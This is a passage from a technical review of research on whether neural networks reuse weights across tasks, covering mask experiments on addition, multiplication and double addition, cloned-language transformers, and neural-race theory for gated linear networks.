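The LSTM has about a fifteenth as many weights as the feedforward network, which could also make its operations harder to separate. Networks that are too small for their task share more weights. For example, if addition needs 1,000 weights and multiplication needs 3,800, a network with only 4,000 weights has to use at least 800 of them for both. Someone who measured the overlap might conclude that the shared weights compute something the operations have in common, even if the overlap was only due to the network's small size.

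To see how much size matters, Csordás and colleagues measured what proportion of addition's weights also served multiplication in feedforward networks of four sizes:

| Hidden layers | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|
| 400, 400 and 200 units | 0.26 million |
| four of 800 units | 2.0 million |
| four of 2,000 units | 12.1 million |
| four of 4,000 units | 48 million |

Even the smallest of these networks can solve the task, but the proportion of shared weights still changed with network size. Being large enough to learn both operations therefore doesn't determine how much a network shares. At the two middle sizes, total sharing was roughly between 30% and 50% across the penalty strengths tested.

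Csordás and colleagues conclude that one should use a large enough network, because a small one may share weights only for lack of room. But a very large network can also mislead, because overlap can fall as a network grows even without any tendency to keep different operations apart. If addition's 1,000 weights and multiplication's 3,800 were chosen independently of each other from 10,000 weights, they would have about 380 in common, which is 38% of addition's weights. If they were chosen from ten million, they would probably have none in common. In these experiments, common inputs and outputs make the choices far from independent, but a percentage measured at one network size is still not a fixed property of the two operations.

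### How far this supports specialisation

The feedforward network provides reasonable evidence of partial specialisation. It starts out responding in much the same way to a+b and a×b, but by the end of training it keeps most of its multiplication performance when every weight in addition's mask is removed. The evidence for the LSTM is much weaker and comes mainly from the lower overlap in the middle layers.

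Csordás and colleagues describe the result more favourably in some places than in others, and their more cautious descriptions fit the table better. They list specialisation among the properties of typical networks, and conclude from this experiment that there is "some bias" towards it. But they call the separation limited when discussing the inverted masks, and elsewhere call it inadequate for functions with the same inputs and outputs. They also doubt that it would prevent catastrophic forgetting. That doubt seems right, at least for addition, because further training on multiplication alone could change any of the weights whose removal brings addition down to 20%.

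It is also unclear how many weights these two operations should share. The formula for a×b above contains two additions, so a network could sensibly reuse its adder inside its multiplier. If the multiplier contained all of addition's weights, removing multiplication's weights would also destroy addition, and the network would look unspecialised by this test. Some of the measured overlap could be this kind of reuse and some could be left over from the common starting point, but the masks don't distinguish between the two.

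It would be useful to compare this overlap with the overlap between several masks for the same operation. *Break It Down* made that comparison in an image network trained on a task with two subroutines, using three masks for each. Masks for the same subroutine overlapped substantially more than masks for different ones. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the one for different subroutines counts only weights that all three masks for a subroutine had in common. Still, the result suggests that partial separation also occurs outside arithmetic.

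Addition and subtraction seem to share much more. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examined small transformers trained on both, some of which started from the weights of a model that could already add. In those models, most of the inherited components came to serve at least two of three kinds of question: additions, subtractions with a positive answer, and subtractions with a negative answer. Models that learned both operations from scratch also reused components extensively, so the reuse was not just a result of starting from a model that could add. The paper attributes it to a structure common to all three kinds of question, in which each pair of digits leads to a single digit of the answer.

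Addition seems to share more with subtraction than with multiplication, even though the inputs and outputs are the same. This suggests that similarity between operations also matters, at least when they have the same inputs and outputs. But the comparison is loose, because the networks differ in architecture and the transformer study counts whole components, which two operations can both use without using the same weights inside them.

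## The same addition performed twice through separate inputs and outputs

If networks reuse weights for similar computations, two identical additions should share nearly all their weights. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute both a+b and c+d modulo 100. Each sum uses its own half of the 80 inputs and 40 outputs, so the two have only the hidden layers in common. Because separate inputs and outputs already favor separate weights, finding shared weights here would be more informative than finding separate ones.

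Csordás and colleagues expected to find shared weights because they assumed that a network would learn to route the second pair of inputs, c and d, into an existing adder more easily than it would learn addition a second time.

### Removing the reasons for a second adder

The two sums use the same operation, the same encoding and numbers drawn from the same distribution, so no difference between the tasks requires different weights. The network also doesn't have to select an operation.

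A feedforward network that receives all four numbers at once needs two adders to compute both sums. Each hidden unit has only one value per pass, so a single adder can't compute 12+45 and 36+48 at the same time. Csordás and colleagues therefore run the network twice, once with a and b on the inputs and zeros in place of c and d, and once the other way round. One adder could then handle both passes.

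An LSTM runs over several steps, so it could add one pair and then the other with the same weights. In one version of the experiment, the network receives both pairs for six steps and outputs both sums at the last step. It can compute the sums one after the other or simultaneously, which takes two adders. The "forced" version prevents simultaneous computation by presenting the pairs separately. The LSTM receives a and b for three steps and outputs their sum, then does the same with c and d.

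In the forced version, one reason remains why the network might not reuse the same adder for both sums. The hidden state carries over from the first sum to the second, so it still depends on a and b when the network reads c and d. An adder that works from a blank state may not work from this one.

### What survives when one sum loses its weights

The masks for the two sums overlapped little in all three set-ups. The separate inputs and outputs guarantee that the sums share no weights in the first and last layers, so only the layers in between are informative about weight reuse.

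Csordás and colleagues confirmed the result with inverted masks, which remove every weight that one sum was found to need. They tested both sums with those weights removed, then repeated the test with only the hidden layers' masks inverted. In the repeat, the input and output layers kept the weights in a mask trained on the full task. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs, in percent.

| Network | Sum that loses its weights | All layers: that sum | All layers: other sum | Hidden layers only: that sum | Hidden layers only: other sum |
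|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | a+b | 20 | 94 | 7 | 62 |
| Feedforward | c+d | 21 | 92 | 8 | 63 |
| LSTM | a+b | 2 | 100 | 16 | 97 |
| LSTM | c+d | 2 | 99 | 16 | 99 |
| LSTM (forced) | a+b | 4 | 96 | 25 | 94 |
| LSTM (forced) | c+d | 3 | 99 | 42 | 76 |

After the weights for a+b were removed from every layer, the feedforward network still got 94% of the c+d sums right, and the ordinary LSTM got them all right. By comparison, removing the weights for addition left the feedforward network with 69% accuracy on multiplication. Two copies of the same operation were therefore easier to separate than two different operations.

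The drop in accuracy on a+b in the same test is less informative. Inverting the mask in every layer also removes the connections from a and b to the hidden layers, so a+b would fail even if the hidden layers contained a working adder. The hidden-layer test avoids this problem by keeping the input connections that the full task needs, and accuracy on a+b still falls to 7% in the feedforward network and 16% in the LSTM.

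The hidden-layer test also makes the two sums look less separate. In the feedforward network, accuracy on the other sum drops to a little over 60%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points between runs. Csordás and colleagues report no difference between the two LSTM versions, which is true when they invert every layer. But when they invert only the hidden layers, the forced LSTM keeps 42% accuracy on c+d after losing c+d's weights, and its accuracy on a+b falls to 76%. Its two sums seem to be less separate than the ordinary LSTM's.

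### A network edited to share

If a method repeatedly shows no sharing, it might be unable to detect it. Csordás and colleagues ruled this out with a feedforward network in which they had copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, forcing both sums to use the same hidden weights. The two masks overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. The first and last layers still showed no overlap because each pair has its own copy of the same weights there. They couldn't edit an LSTM as easily because its hidden state would have caused conflicts.

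The check also extends the evidence that masks are stable from the small image classifiers in the repeated-mask test to an arithmetic network with about 12 million weights. Two separate rounds of mask training selected nearly the same weights. If mask training chose at random among several equally good adders, the two masks would have differed even in the edited network.

### Spare adders

The 7% in the table helps explain why both sums stayed at around 90% when Csordás and colleagues inverted a hidden-layer mask but left the input and output layers complete. Both tests remove a+b's hidden weights and differ only in the input and output layers. The mask trained on the full task is penalized for every weight it keeps, so it probably keeps the connections to one good route for each sum and drops the rest. Removing the hidden part of that route then leaves a+b with no working route. When the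 input and output layers are complete, the dropped connections are back, and a+b can use a spare route.

Redundant routes weaken the claim that the two sums are independent, because they can hide sharing. Suppose both sums use the same two adders, P and Q, but the mask for a+b keeps only P and the mask for c+d keeps only Q. Every result that supports separate adders would still appear.

The edited network is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because both sums certainly used all the same adders there, and the masks agreed. For the masks to disagree in the ordinary network, a+b must rely more on P and c+d more on Q, though the sums could still share both adders to some extent.

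A direct test would be to keep only Q in the hidden layers, leave the input and output layers complete, and see whether the network can still compute a+b. If it can, Q serves both sums. If not, the spare routes for a+b serve only that sum, and the network has learned addition more than twice. The 800-unit version would suit this test because it behaved normally when only half its layers were masked and probably has fewer spare routes.

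The experiment shows that the network can compute each sum without the weights in the other's mask, but the intact network may still use those weights for both sums.

### Why two input layers rarely agree on a code

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the two sums share so few weights because routing data is hard to learn when the same weights also transform it. One adder can serve both pairs only if a given number reaches it as the same pattern of activity, whichever pair it comes from.

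A tiny case shows how two codes can clash. Let each number be 0 or 1, and let the first layer represent it with two hidden units:

| Value | Code learned for a and b | Code learned for c and d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both codes are equally good, but an adder that has learned from a and b treats activity in the second unit as a 1. If c and d are both 1 and their code represents 1 as (1, 0), the adder receives (1, 0) twice, computes 0+0 and returns 0 instead of 2.

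Two randomly chosen codes for two values agree half the time. For ten digits with one unit each, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible codes, so two random codes agree about once in 3.6 million tries. Real networks spread each digit over many of their 2,000 units, so exact agreement by chance is practically impossible.

The random weights of an untrained network don't favor sharing between the two additions. When 12 and 45 arrive as c and d, they pass through different weights than when they arrive as a and b. Without the constants, the totals in the first hidden layer have a correlation of zero between the two cases, compared with 4/5 between 12+45 and 12×45 on common inputs.

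Gradient descent could fix a clash by changing the input weights for c and d until their code matches the adder's. It could also keep their code and change later weights so that other hidden units learn to add using it. Both changes reduce the loss. Early in training there is no finished adder to match, because both codes and both sums are developing at once.

The edited network proves that a shared solution exists, but not that training fails to share because that solution is hard to find. Training may be no more likely to produce one adder than two, even when both solutions are easy to find. To test this, one could initialize the input and output weights for c and d as copies of those for a and b, then train normally. If the network kept a single adder, the obstacle would be finding the common code, but if it developed two, the routing explanation would be incomplete.

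### Small networks that do find a common code

Earlier work found that gradient descent can align separate inputs. In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland trained a network with four hidden units on two Latin and two Greek letters. Given a letter, the network had to indicate which letters can come before it. For R, these are P and D, as in "draw", and for L, they are P and S. The Greek letters had the same pattern but used their own inputs and outputs.

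In about 75% of runs, the network learned the common structure. It produced the same pattern on both groups of outputs, but lowered the values in the wrong group below zero, so the output nonlinearity set them to zero.

Lampinen and colleagues traced this to an intermediate stage of training. The network has learned which outputs belong to which alphabet but doesn't yet distinguish R from L, so it gives 0.5 for both D and S. Suppose one hidden unit happens to respond more to R than to L, and also more to one Greek letter than to the other. Using this unit to move the two values for R to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces their squared error from 0.50 to 0.32. The unit also disturbs two Greek outputs by 0.1 each, but this adds only 0.02, so sharing it reduces the total error at this stage. A network without the nonlinearity has to remove the disturbance later, and loses the common structure in the process.

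These networks didn't share weights in the sense that the masks measure. They have a single hidden layer, so every weight is attached to an input or output that belongs to one alphabet. The two alphabets share the code instead, which Csordás and colleagues think is hard to learn.

But the letter task makes a common code unusually easy. The pattern holds whichever Greek letter R is matched with, so neither match is wrong. For addition modulo 100, there are 100! ways to match the numbers 0 to 99 in one copy with those in the other, and only 40 of them keep every correct sum correct.

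Lampinen and colleagues also tried a harder problem, with two family trees that had the same structure but separate names and relation words. With 12 hidden units, all 100 networks extracted at least three components that reflected a match between the families, including matches in which one tree was flipped left to right with the sexes reversed. So a common code can emerge in tasks with more than two items. But sharing a code would help a network with 12 hidden units and 104 facts to learn far more than it would help one with layers of 2,000 units.

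In a follow-up study, *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) trained networks on chains of simple functions over symbols. They divided the functions into groups and tested the networks on chains that combined the groups in new ways. Functions from different groups represented the symbols compatibly in the networks that succeeded, but not in those that failed. This fits the routing explanation, although a correlation can't establish that incompatible representations caused the failures.

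### Whether attention solves the problem

Csordás and colleagues argue that attention doesn't solve the routing problem here, even though it moves information between positions according to content. Attention assigns weights to whole lists of numbers, one list per position, and can't rearrange the entries within a list. In the two-sum task all four numbers arrive in a single list, so attention can't move the part that holds c and d to where a and b would be.

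Some recurrent models combine attention with one large block of weights that they apply at every step. Attention selects the block's inputs but doesn't control how data flows inside it, where an adder would have to develop. Networks built from explicit modules have a similar weakness if the modules exchange information as one fixed-size list. A module that adds the first two numbers in the list can't be reused to add the last two.

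Csordás and colleagues accept that attention might help if all functions used the same inputs and outputs and the network performed one function per step. But no mechanism limits the network to one function per step, and addition and multiplication were poorly separated when they shared inputs and outputs.

It isn't obvious how a network should divide its data for attention. To sort pairs of numbers by the first number, for example, it has to read that number alone at one stage and move the whole pair at another.

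Much of this argument depends on how the data is laid out. A language model places each word, or piece of a word, at its own position, so attention can fetch any of them separately. The same weights in a layer then process every position. The model could still encode two sets of symbols differently even if they have the same meaning.

### Two copies of English

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested this with transformers. They duplicated the English vocabulary, so that every word piece had two unrelated symbols, and wrote each passage in one version or the other. The two "languages" share a grammar and meanings but no symbols. This setup is very close to double addition, and both languages can use the 85 million weights between the inputs and outputs.

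The measure of performance was *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word piece better. A model trained on ordinary English reached 21.9 with all the training text and 25.3 with half of it. A model trained on an equal mix of the two copies reached 26.1 on each, slightly worse than the model trained on half the text, so the text in one copy did not help with the other.

The internal measurements are consistent with this. The vectors (lists of numbers) for the two symbols that stand for the same word piece had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The gradients for the same passage in the two copies had a similarity of only 0.07, so the weight changes from learning one copy did little to help with the other.

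This is valuable support for Csordás and colleagues because it doesn't rely on masks. If the two languages had shared a pool of spare subnetworks, each should have benefited from the other's training text.

However, the result changed when Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on 90% of one copy and 10% of the other. Its perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained only on that 10%. The similarity of matching symbols rose to 0.28, and the similarity of the gradients rose to 0.53.

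The total amount of text in each copy may matter less than the balance at any one time. In another run, one copy made up 90% of the text in the first half of training and 10% in the second half, so the totals were equal. Perplexity was 26.5 on the copy that dominated first and 24.4 on the other, compared with 26.1 on both under a constant equal mix. With twice as much text, the changing mix did better than the constant mix on both copies.

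A likely reason is that the dominant copy establishes a code early, and the rarer copy's symbols can then move towards it. With an equal mix, two codes form at once. Double addition resembles the equal mix because both sums get the same amount of training. Researchers could use existing methods to train a network on nine examples of a+b for every one of c+d, and the results from cloned languages suggest that this could produce a shared adder.

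When a model was trained on ten equally common copies of English, each with a tenth of the text, learning each copy also improved performance on the others, and perplexity was about 35.5. This agrees with a theory that predicts more sharing when networks combine many inputs and outputs. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the model was running out of capacity, which forced sharing between the copies.

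The effect was much weaker with real languages. In models trained on English and French, the language with less training data still benefited from the one with more, but an unequal mix didn't bring their internal representations closer together. Even for the cloned languages, similar gradients are only indirect evidence that the languages depend on the same weights.

### Inputs and outputs against similarity

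From their two arithmetic experiments, Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. There are four combinations to consider, and they ran two:

| | Common inputs and outputs | Separate inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Different functions | a+b and a×b: partial sharing | a+b and c×d: not run |
| Same function | a+b under two different labels: not run | a+b and c+d: little sharing |

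The two experiments differ both in the functions and in the inputs and outputs, so it may seem that they can't separate the two influences. They do support the word "more", however. Let $s$ stand for the amount of sharing in each cell, and start from the same function on common inputs and outputs. Separating the inputs and outputs lowers sharing by $s_{\text{same, common}} - s_{\text{same, separate}}$. Making the functions different lowers it by $s_{\text{same, common}} - s_{\text{different, common}}$. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives

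$$s_{\text{different, common}} - s_{\text{same, separate}}$$

The unknown cell cancels out, and both remaining cells have results. Addition and multiplication shared more weights than the two additions did, so separating the inputs and outputs must have a larger effect than changing the operation.

The size of each effect depends on the missing cells. Suppose addition shares 40% of its weights with multiplication and none with a second addition that has separate inputs and outputs. One could train a network on a+b with two extra inputs, "task 1" and "task 2", which both mean "add". If the two tasks shared all their weights, changing the function would reduce sharing by 60 percentage points and changing the inputs and outputs would reduce it by 100, so the similarity of the functions would matter a lot. If they shared only 45%, changing the function would reduce sharing by just 5 points, and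 similarity would hardly matter. Csordás and colleagues also make the stronger claim that "rather trivial" common interfaces can explain most of the sharing, which requires a result like the second.

Training a network on a+b and c×d would show whether the similarity of two tasks affects how many weights they share when their inputs and outputs are separate. If a+b and c×d shared as few weights as a+b and c+d, similarity would make no difference. If they shared even fewer, some of the small overlap between the two additions would be real reuse.

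A fair comparison would need to use the same settings in all four cells and leave out the first and last layers, where separate inputs and outputs make sharing impossible. For the feedforward network, Csordás and colleagues used a mask penalty four times as strong for double addition as for addition and multiplication, which could have lowered the overlap in double addition.

Tasks can also share only some of their inputs. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two sets of entities with the same network of relations. Each entity had its own symbol, but both sets used the same symbols for the relations. The training data also matched 90% of the entities with their counterparts in the other set, and the models were tested on matching the rest.

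The models first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two relations, and matched the remaining entities only later, after the codes of corresponding entities had aligned. This never happened with just 100 relations. Mild *weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, made it happen earlier, but strong weight decay prevented it. Models of width 128 or 256 were more likely to succeed than models of width 64 or 512.

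These models get far more help from common relations and stated matches than a+b and c+d give each other, yet they still align their codes late in training. Csordás and colleagues trained their double-addition networks for 20,000 steps and list no weight decay among the settings. The networks were nearly perfect at both sums by then, but longer training might have produced a common code.

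## A theory that predicts sharing when many inputs and outputs are combined

In double addition, each pair of inputs leads to only one set of outputs, a and b to one and c and d to the other. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks that have to map each group of inputs to several groups of outputs. Its equations predict that such networks tend to share weights, because shared weights learn faster than separate ones. This advantage grows with the number of input-output combinations in training.

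### Linear layers with switches

The equations describe a *gated deep linear network*. Its layers only multiply and add, without the nonlinear function φ, but *gates* can switch units and connections on or off for each example. With the gates fixed, the network computes a linear function. Because the gate settings change between examples, the network can also compute nonlinear functions.

A standard small example is XOR, where a network must determine whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, are the same or different. Saxe and colleagues solved it with four pathways, each open for one of the four possible input pairs. The error fell along almost the same curve as in an ordinary *ReLU* network with 128 hidden units and small initial weights. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), where z is its weighted input, so it acts as a linear unit with a gate that is open only when z is positive. The unit's own weights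 control that gate, whereas Saxe and colleagues set every gate in advance and supply the settings with the data.

The main task has M groups of input units and M groups of output units, joined by three layers of weights. Each example presents an item to one input group and requires a response from one output group. The gates open those two groups and close all the others, while the middle layer of weights stays open. There are M² routes from an input group to an output group. The correct response to an item is the same on every route, so one middle layer could serve them all. Each input group trains with K of the M output groups, so training covers KM routes.

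### Why shared weights learn faster

Every route that crosses a layer of weights adds its own term to that layer's gradient:

$$\tau\frac{dW}{dt} = \sum_{p} W_{\text{after}}^{T}\,E_p\,W_{\text{before}}^{T}$$

The sum runs over the routes p that cross the layer. $E_p$ is the error that remains on route p, averaged over all training examples. $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ are the products of the weights on that route before and after this layer, and τ sets the learning speed. If two routes have the same error, the same $W_{\text{before}}$ and the same $W_{\text{after}}$, their terms are identical and the layer learns twice as fast as it would with only one of them.

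Suppose each of the KM routes gets an equal share of the examples, so that each contributes 1/(KM) of a full gradient. The weights leading out of one input group lie on K routes, so they receive K/(KM) = 1/M of a full gradient, as do the weights leading into one output group. The middle layer lies on all KM routes, so it receives the full gradient.

To find out how fast the whole network learns, Saxe and colleagues use a *singular value decomposition*. This splits the mapping from items to responses into independent patterns, each linking one mixture of inputs to one mixture of outputs. One number per layer then measures how strongly the layer transmits a pattern. Let $B_1$ be this strength in the input and output layers, which they assume to be equal, and $B_2$ the strength in the middle layer. For each pattern,

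$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{M}B_2B_1\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right] \qquad\qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = B_1^2\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right]$$

S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs in the data, and D measures how much the inputs vary along it. The term in brackets is the remaining error, which reaches zero when the three layers together transmit the pattern at strength S/D.

These equations assume that every route uses the same middle layer. The task also has solutions with less sharing, such as a separate pathway for each route, or one pathway for every two input and two output groups. Let P be the number of routes that pass through one hidden pathway. If training covers all M² routes, then

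$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}B_2B_1\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right] \qquad\qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}B_1^2\left[S - B_2B_1^2D\right]$$

With ten input groups and ten output groups, the factors in front are:

| Routes per hidden pathway (P) | Input and output layers | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 (full sharing) | 0.1 | 1 |

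Full sharing multiplies the factor for the outer layers by 10 and the factor for the middle layer by 100. Each layer also grows in proportion to the strength of the others, so the layers speed each other up. Solving the equations for very small, equal starting strengths shows that the fully shared solution starts growing quickly about 24 times sooner than the unshared one.

A network with random starting weights contains weak versions of both a shared pathway and separate ones. Training strengthens both because both reduce the same error, but the shared pathway grows faster. Once the error is gone, no gradient is left to strengthen the separate pathways, even though they would have worked just as well. Saxe and colleagues call this a *neural race*.

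*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) argues that shared representations speed up learning but make it harder for a network to perform several tasks at once. Saxe and colleagues avoid this problem because their gates never open more than one route at a time.

### Transfer to routes outside training

The reduced equations describe a network that already shares, so Saxe and colleagues also tested whether training from ordinary random weights leads to sharing. They simulated a network with seven input and seven output groups and trained it on 28 of the 49 routes, four outputs per input. The data had only four items, each with seven features. When the network started from small random weights, its error closely followed the curve predicted for full sharing. An item produced a similar pattern of hidden activity whichever input group it came from, and the network answered correctly on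 the 21 untrained routes.

A common code makes this transfer possible. An input group learns to map its items into the code from training on any route, and an output group learns to decode it from training on any other. The two can then work together even if they were never trained together, provided the gates open the right pair.

Saxe and colleagues used ten input groups and ten output groups, and varied how many outputs each input was trained on. When each input was trained on only a few outputs, errors on the untrained input-output routes were high. Transfer to untrained routes became reliable once training covered about 40% of all routes.

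They repeated the test with images. For the MNIST digits, they combined 100 fixed shuffles of the pixels with 100 shuffles of the class labels, which gave 10,000 tasks. For CIFAR-10, they combined 40 rotations of the photographs with 40 shuffles of the labels, which gave 1,600 tasks. A frozen, pretrained image network first turned each photograph into a list of 512 numbers. On both datasets, once training covered about 40% of the combinations, accuracy on the untrained ones was close to accuracy on the trained ones. When they added a mild nonlinearity to the network, about 25% was enough on MNIST with 1,600 tasks.

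All routes in these image networks must use the same middle weights, so the experiments test whether the input groups learn a common code, not whether the network builds one middle layer or several. On MNIST, the small hidden layer may also have encouraged a common code. A separate code for ten classes takes up to ten directions in hidden activity, so separate codes for 100 input groups could need 1,000 directions, but the layer had only 128 units. The CIFAR-10 network had 1,024 units for 40 groups, whose separate codes would need at most 400 directions, so its result is better evidence that learning speed favors sharing.

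In the equations, shared weights have an advantage at every K and sharing never takes over suddenly, so the 40% figure isn't a general threshold. Which combinations the network sees also matters. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) compared training sets for a robot task with 64 combinations of instructions. Training on 16 combinations, chosen so that every pair of instruction values occurred once, led to 78.2% success on combinations outside training, while training on all 64 led to 78.6% success overall. Small random sets did poorly, even though they included every instruction value.

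Image classifiers also benefit from more varied combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on combinations of visual concepts the models had not seen. More examples of the same combinations weren't enough to eliminate the drop, but training on more combinations helped.

Transfer alone is weaker evidence of reuse than transfer together with matching hidden activity. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many reported successes on new combinations may be artifacts of benchmark design. The four-item simulations are more convincing evidence of reuse because Saxe and colleagues compared the hidden activity directly.

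### Small and large starting weights

All of these results depend on small starting weights. In the simulations, networks learned the trained routes whatever the size of their starting weights, but only networks with small starting weights could handle the untrained routes. With large starting weights, each input group kept its own random code. The image networks behaved the same way when Saxe and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights between 0.0001 and 10.

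This happens because a pathway grows faster as it gets stronger, so a modest difference in speed produces a larger relative gap when both pathways start small. For example, suppose two pathways each grow in proportion to their own strength, one at twice the rate of the other. If both start at 0.001, the slower one has only reached about 0.03 when the faster one reaches 1. If both start at 0.5, the slower one has reached 0.71 by then, so both pathways stay in use.

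Researchers call these two ways of learning the *rich* and *lazy* regimes. In the rich or feature-learning regime, training changes the hidden activity to suit the task. In the lazy regime, the network is wide and its random hidden activity is already varied enough to solve the task, so the weights hardly need to move. If $w_0$ are the starting weights and Δ is the small change that training makes to them, then the output for an input x is approximately

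$$f(x; w_0+\Delta) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot\Delta$$

The gradient on the right acts as a fixed list of features that depends only on the starting weights, and training determines only how much of each feature the network uses. If two groups of inputs have unrelated features before training, their features therefore remain unrelated afterward.

Hidden units in lazy networks don't form specialised modules either. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) explains that when the output weights start large, training effectively changes only those weights, so the hidden units keep responding to random mixtures of the inputs. If two tasks depended on the same hidden weights in such a network, the overlap would mostly show which random features happened to be useful for both.

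The regime a network trains in depends on the scale of its output as well as the size of its weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that scaling the output down promotes feature learning and scaling it up makes training lazier, even for networks of ordinary width. Saxe and colleagues' main simulations started from weights one-fifth the size given by Xavier initialisation, a common default. Results from networks with standard settings therefore don't cleanly test the theory.

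The relative size of the starting weights in each layer also affects reuse. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network that learns one task and then another. The network is very simple, with one weight per input in each of two layers. When the first layer's weights start smaller than the second's, the network can both reuse the features of the first task and keep adapting them. This helps most when the second task needs only some of those features. In image networks and in transformers that do modular arithmetic, changing the same starting sizes also changed how well the networks generalized on the second task.

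*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) finds that training on several tasks favors both reusing features and using few features overall, and that the two trade off directly. Even a rich network therefore doesn't simply share as much as possible.

### Why two sums gain so little from sharing

The double-addition experiment, where the network learned two adders, has only two input groups and two output groups, with one output per input (M = 2, K = 1), so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. Saxe and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their route counting is easy to apply to it. Each of the two routes gets half of the examples. A middle layer that serves both routes learns from all the examples and has a factor of 1, while a middle layer that serves one route has a factor of 1/2. The input and output layers have a factor of 1/2 in both cases.

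The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's equations and is not reported in the paper. It shows how many times sooner a fully shared solution begins to develop than one with separate weights for every route, if all strengths start very small and equal.

| Setting | M | K | Middle layer, shared | Middle layer, separate | Lead of the shared solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sums | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.3 times |
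| Ten groups, one output each | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 2.4 times |
| Ten groups, four outputs each | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1/40 | 10 times |
| Ten groups, all outputs | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1/100 | 24 times |

A lead of 1.3 could easily disappear if the shared solution is harder to find, which Csordás and colleagues believe is the case when two sets of inputs start with different codes. Although the equations don't describe transformers, the table also fits the experiments with copies of English, where two equally common copies didn't help each other but ten did.

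The 40% figure may not apply to double addition, where each input trains with only one output. Saxe and colleagues measured it with 10, 40 and 100 groups, so 40% meant that each input trained with 4, 16 or 40 outputs. If the figure did apply, we would expect double addition to share, because it trains two of its four possible routes, or 50%.

With K = 1, no output group receives data from two input groups, so the input groups' codes don't have to agree. If a+b and c+d sometimes had to appear on the same output units, the same output weights would have to decode both results, which would favor a common code. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) cites a related proof by Schug and colleagues that a modular network can generalize to an exponential number of combinations after training on a much smaller number,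 provided the trained combinations are connected. The two routes of double addition are not connected, because they have no group in common.

One could therefore train a network to send either sum to either set of outputs, with an extra input that specifies the route. If it trained on all four routes, the shared solution's lead would rise to about 2.5. One could also train it on three routes and test transfer on the fourth. Since the function, the encoding and the number of input groups would stay the same, these experiments would show whether the number of combinations is what matters.

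### What happens without the switches

The gates give Saxe and colleagues' networks a further advantage by closing the outputs that a task doesn't use. Suppose 12+45 produces the same hidden activity whether the numbers arrive as a and b or as c and d. A linear network without gates would then produce the answer on both sets of outputs, because its output weights receive the same activity in both cases. Csordás and colleagues' feedforward network receives zeros for the pair it isn't adding, which works much like a gate on the inputs, but it has no gate on its outputs.

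Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed a linear network without gates. They asked whether it represents a difference, such as that between a square and a circle, in the same way in two contexts, such as when the shapes are red and when they are blue. Their measure, α, is the cosine similarity between the two differences in hidden activity. For a network with one hidden layer, the value at the end of training is

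$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the part of the difference in the raw inputs that reverses between contexts, divided by the part that stays the same. $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the correct outputs.

Double addition is more complicated than this, but the formula can be applied to a small version with two possible values in each of two positions. If the positions have separate input units, the two parts are equally large and $\nu_x$ is 1. If the output units are also separate, $\nu_y$ is 1 too, so α ends at 0 and the network has no common code. If the positions use the same output units instead, $\nu_y$ is 0 and α ends at 1, so this simple network develops a common code even though its inputs are separate.

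This supports Csordás and colleagues' emphasis on inputs and outputs, with two qualifications. Yang and colleagues found that in ReLU networks the alignment depends less on the outputs and more on the inputs, so common outputs may help an ordinary network less than the formula implies. They also found that the size of the starting weights controls how much alignment the network can reach during training.

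Can a network learn its own gates? Sandbrink and colleagues trained a linear network with several blocks of weights, each multiplied by an adjustable gate:

$$y = \sum_p c_p W_p x$$

Gradient descent trained both the blocks $W_p$ and the gates $c_p$. When two tasks alternated in long stretches, each block came to handle one task, and the gates learned to select the right block. This only happened when the gates stayed positive and bounded and, in the main experiments, learned faster than the weights. Without these constraints, both blocks adapted to whichever task was current. The experiment shows that a network can learn gates that keep different functions apart, but because the tasks were unrelated by design, it doesn't show whether a network can learn gates that send two inputs to the same function.

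### From given gates to ReLU networks

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the theory to ReLU networks, which set their own gates. For any ReLU network, one can build a gated linear network with the same outputs throughout training by copying when each hidden unit is on or off. This helps explain the ReLU network only when a few on/off patterns describe the whole network, because each pattern then acts as a pathway whose learning speed can be calculated.

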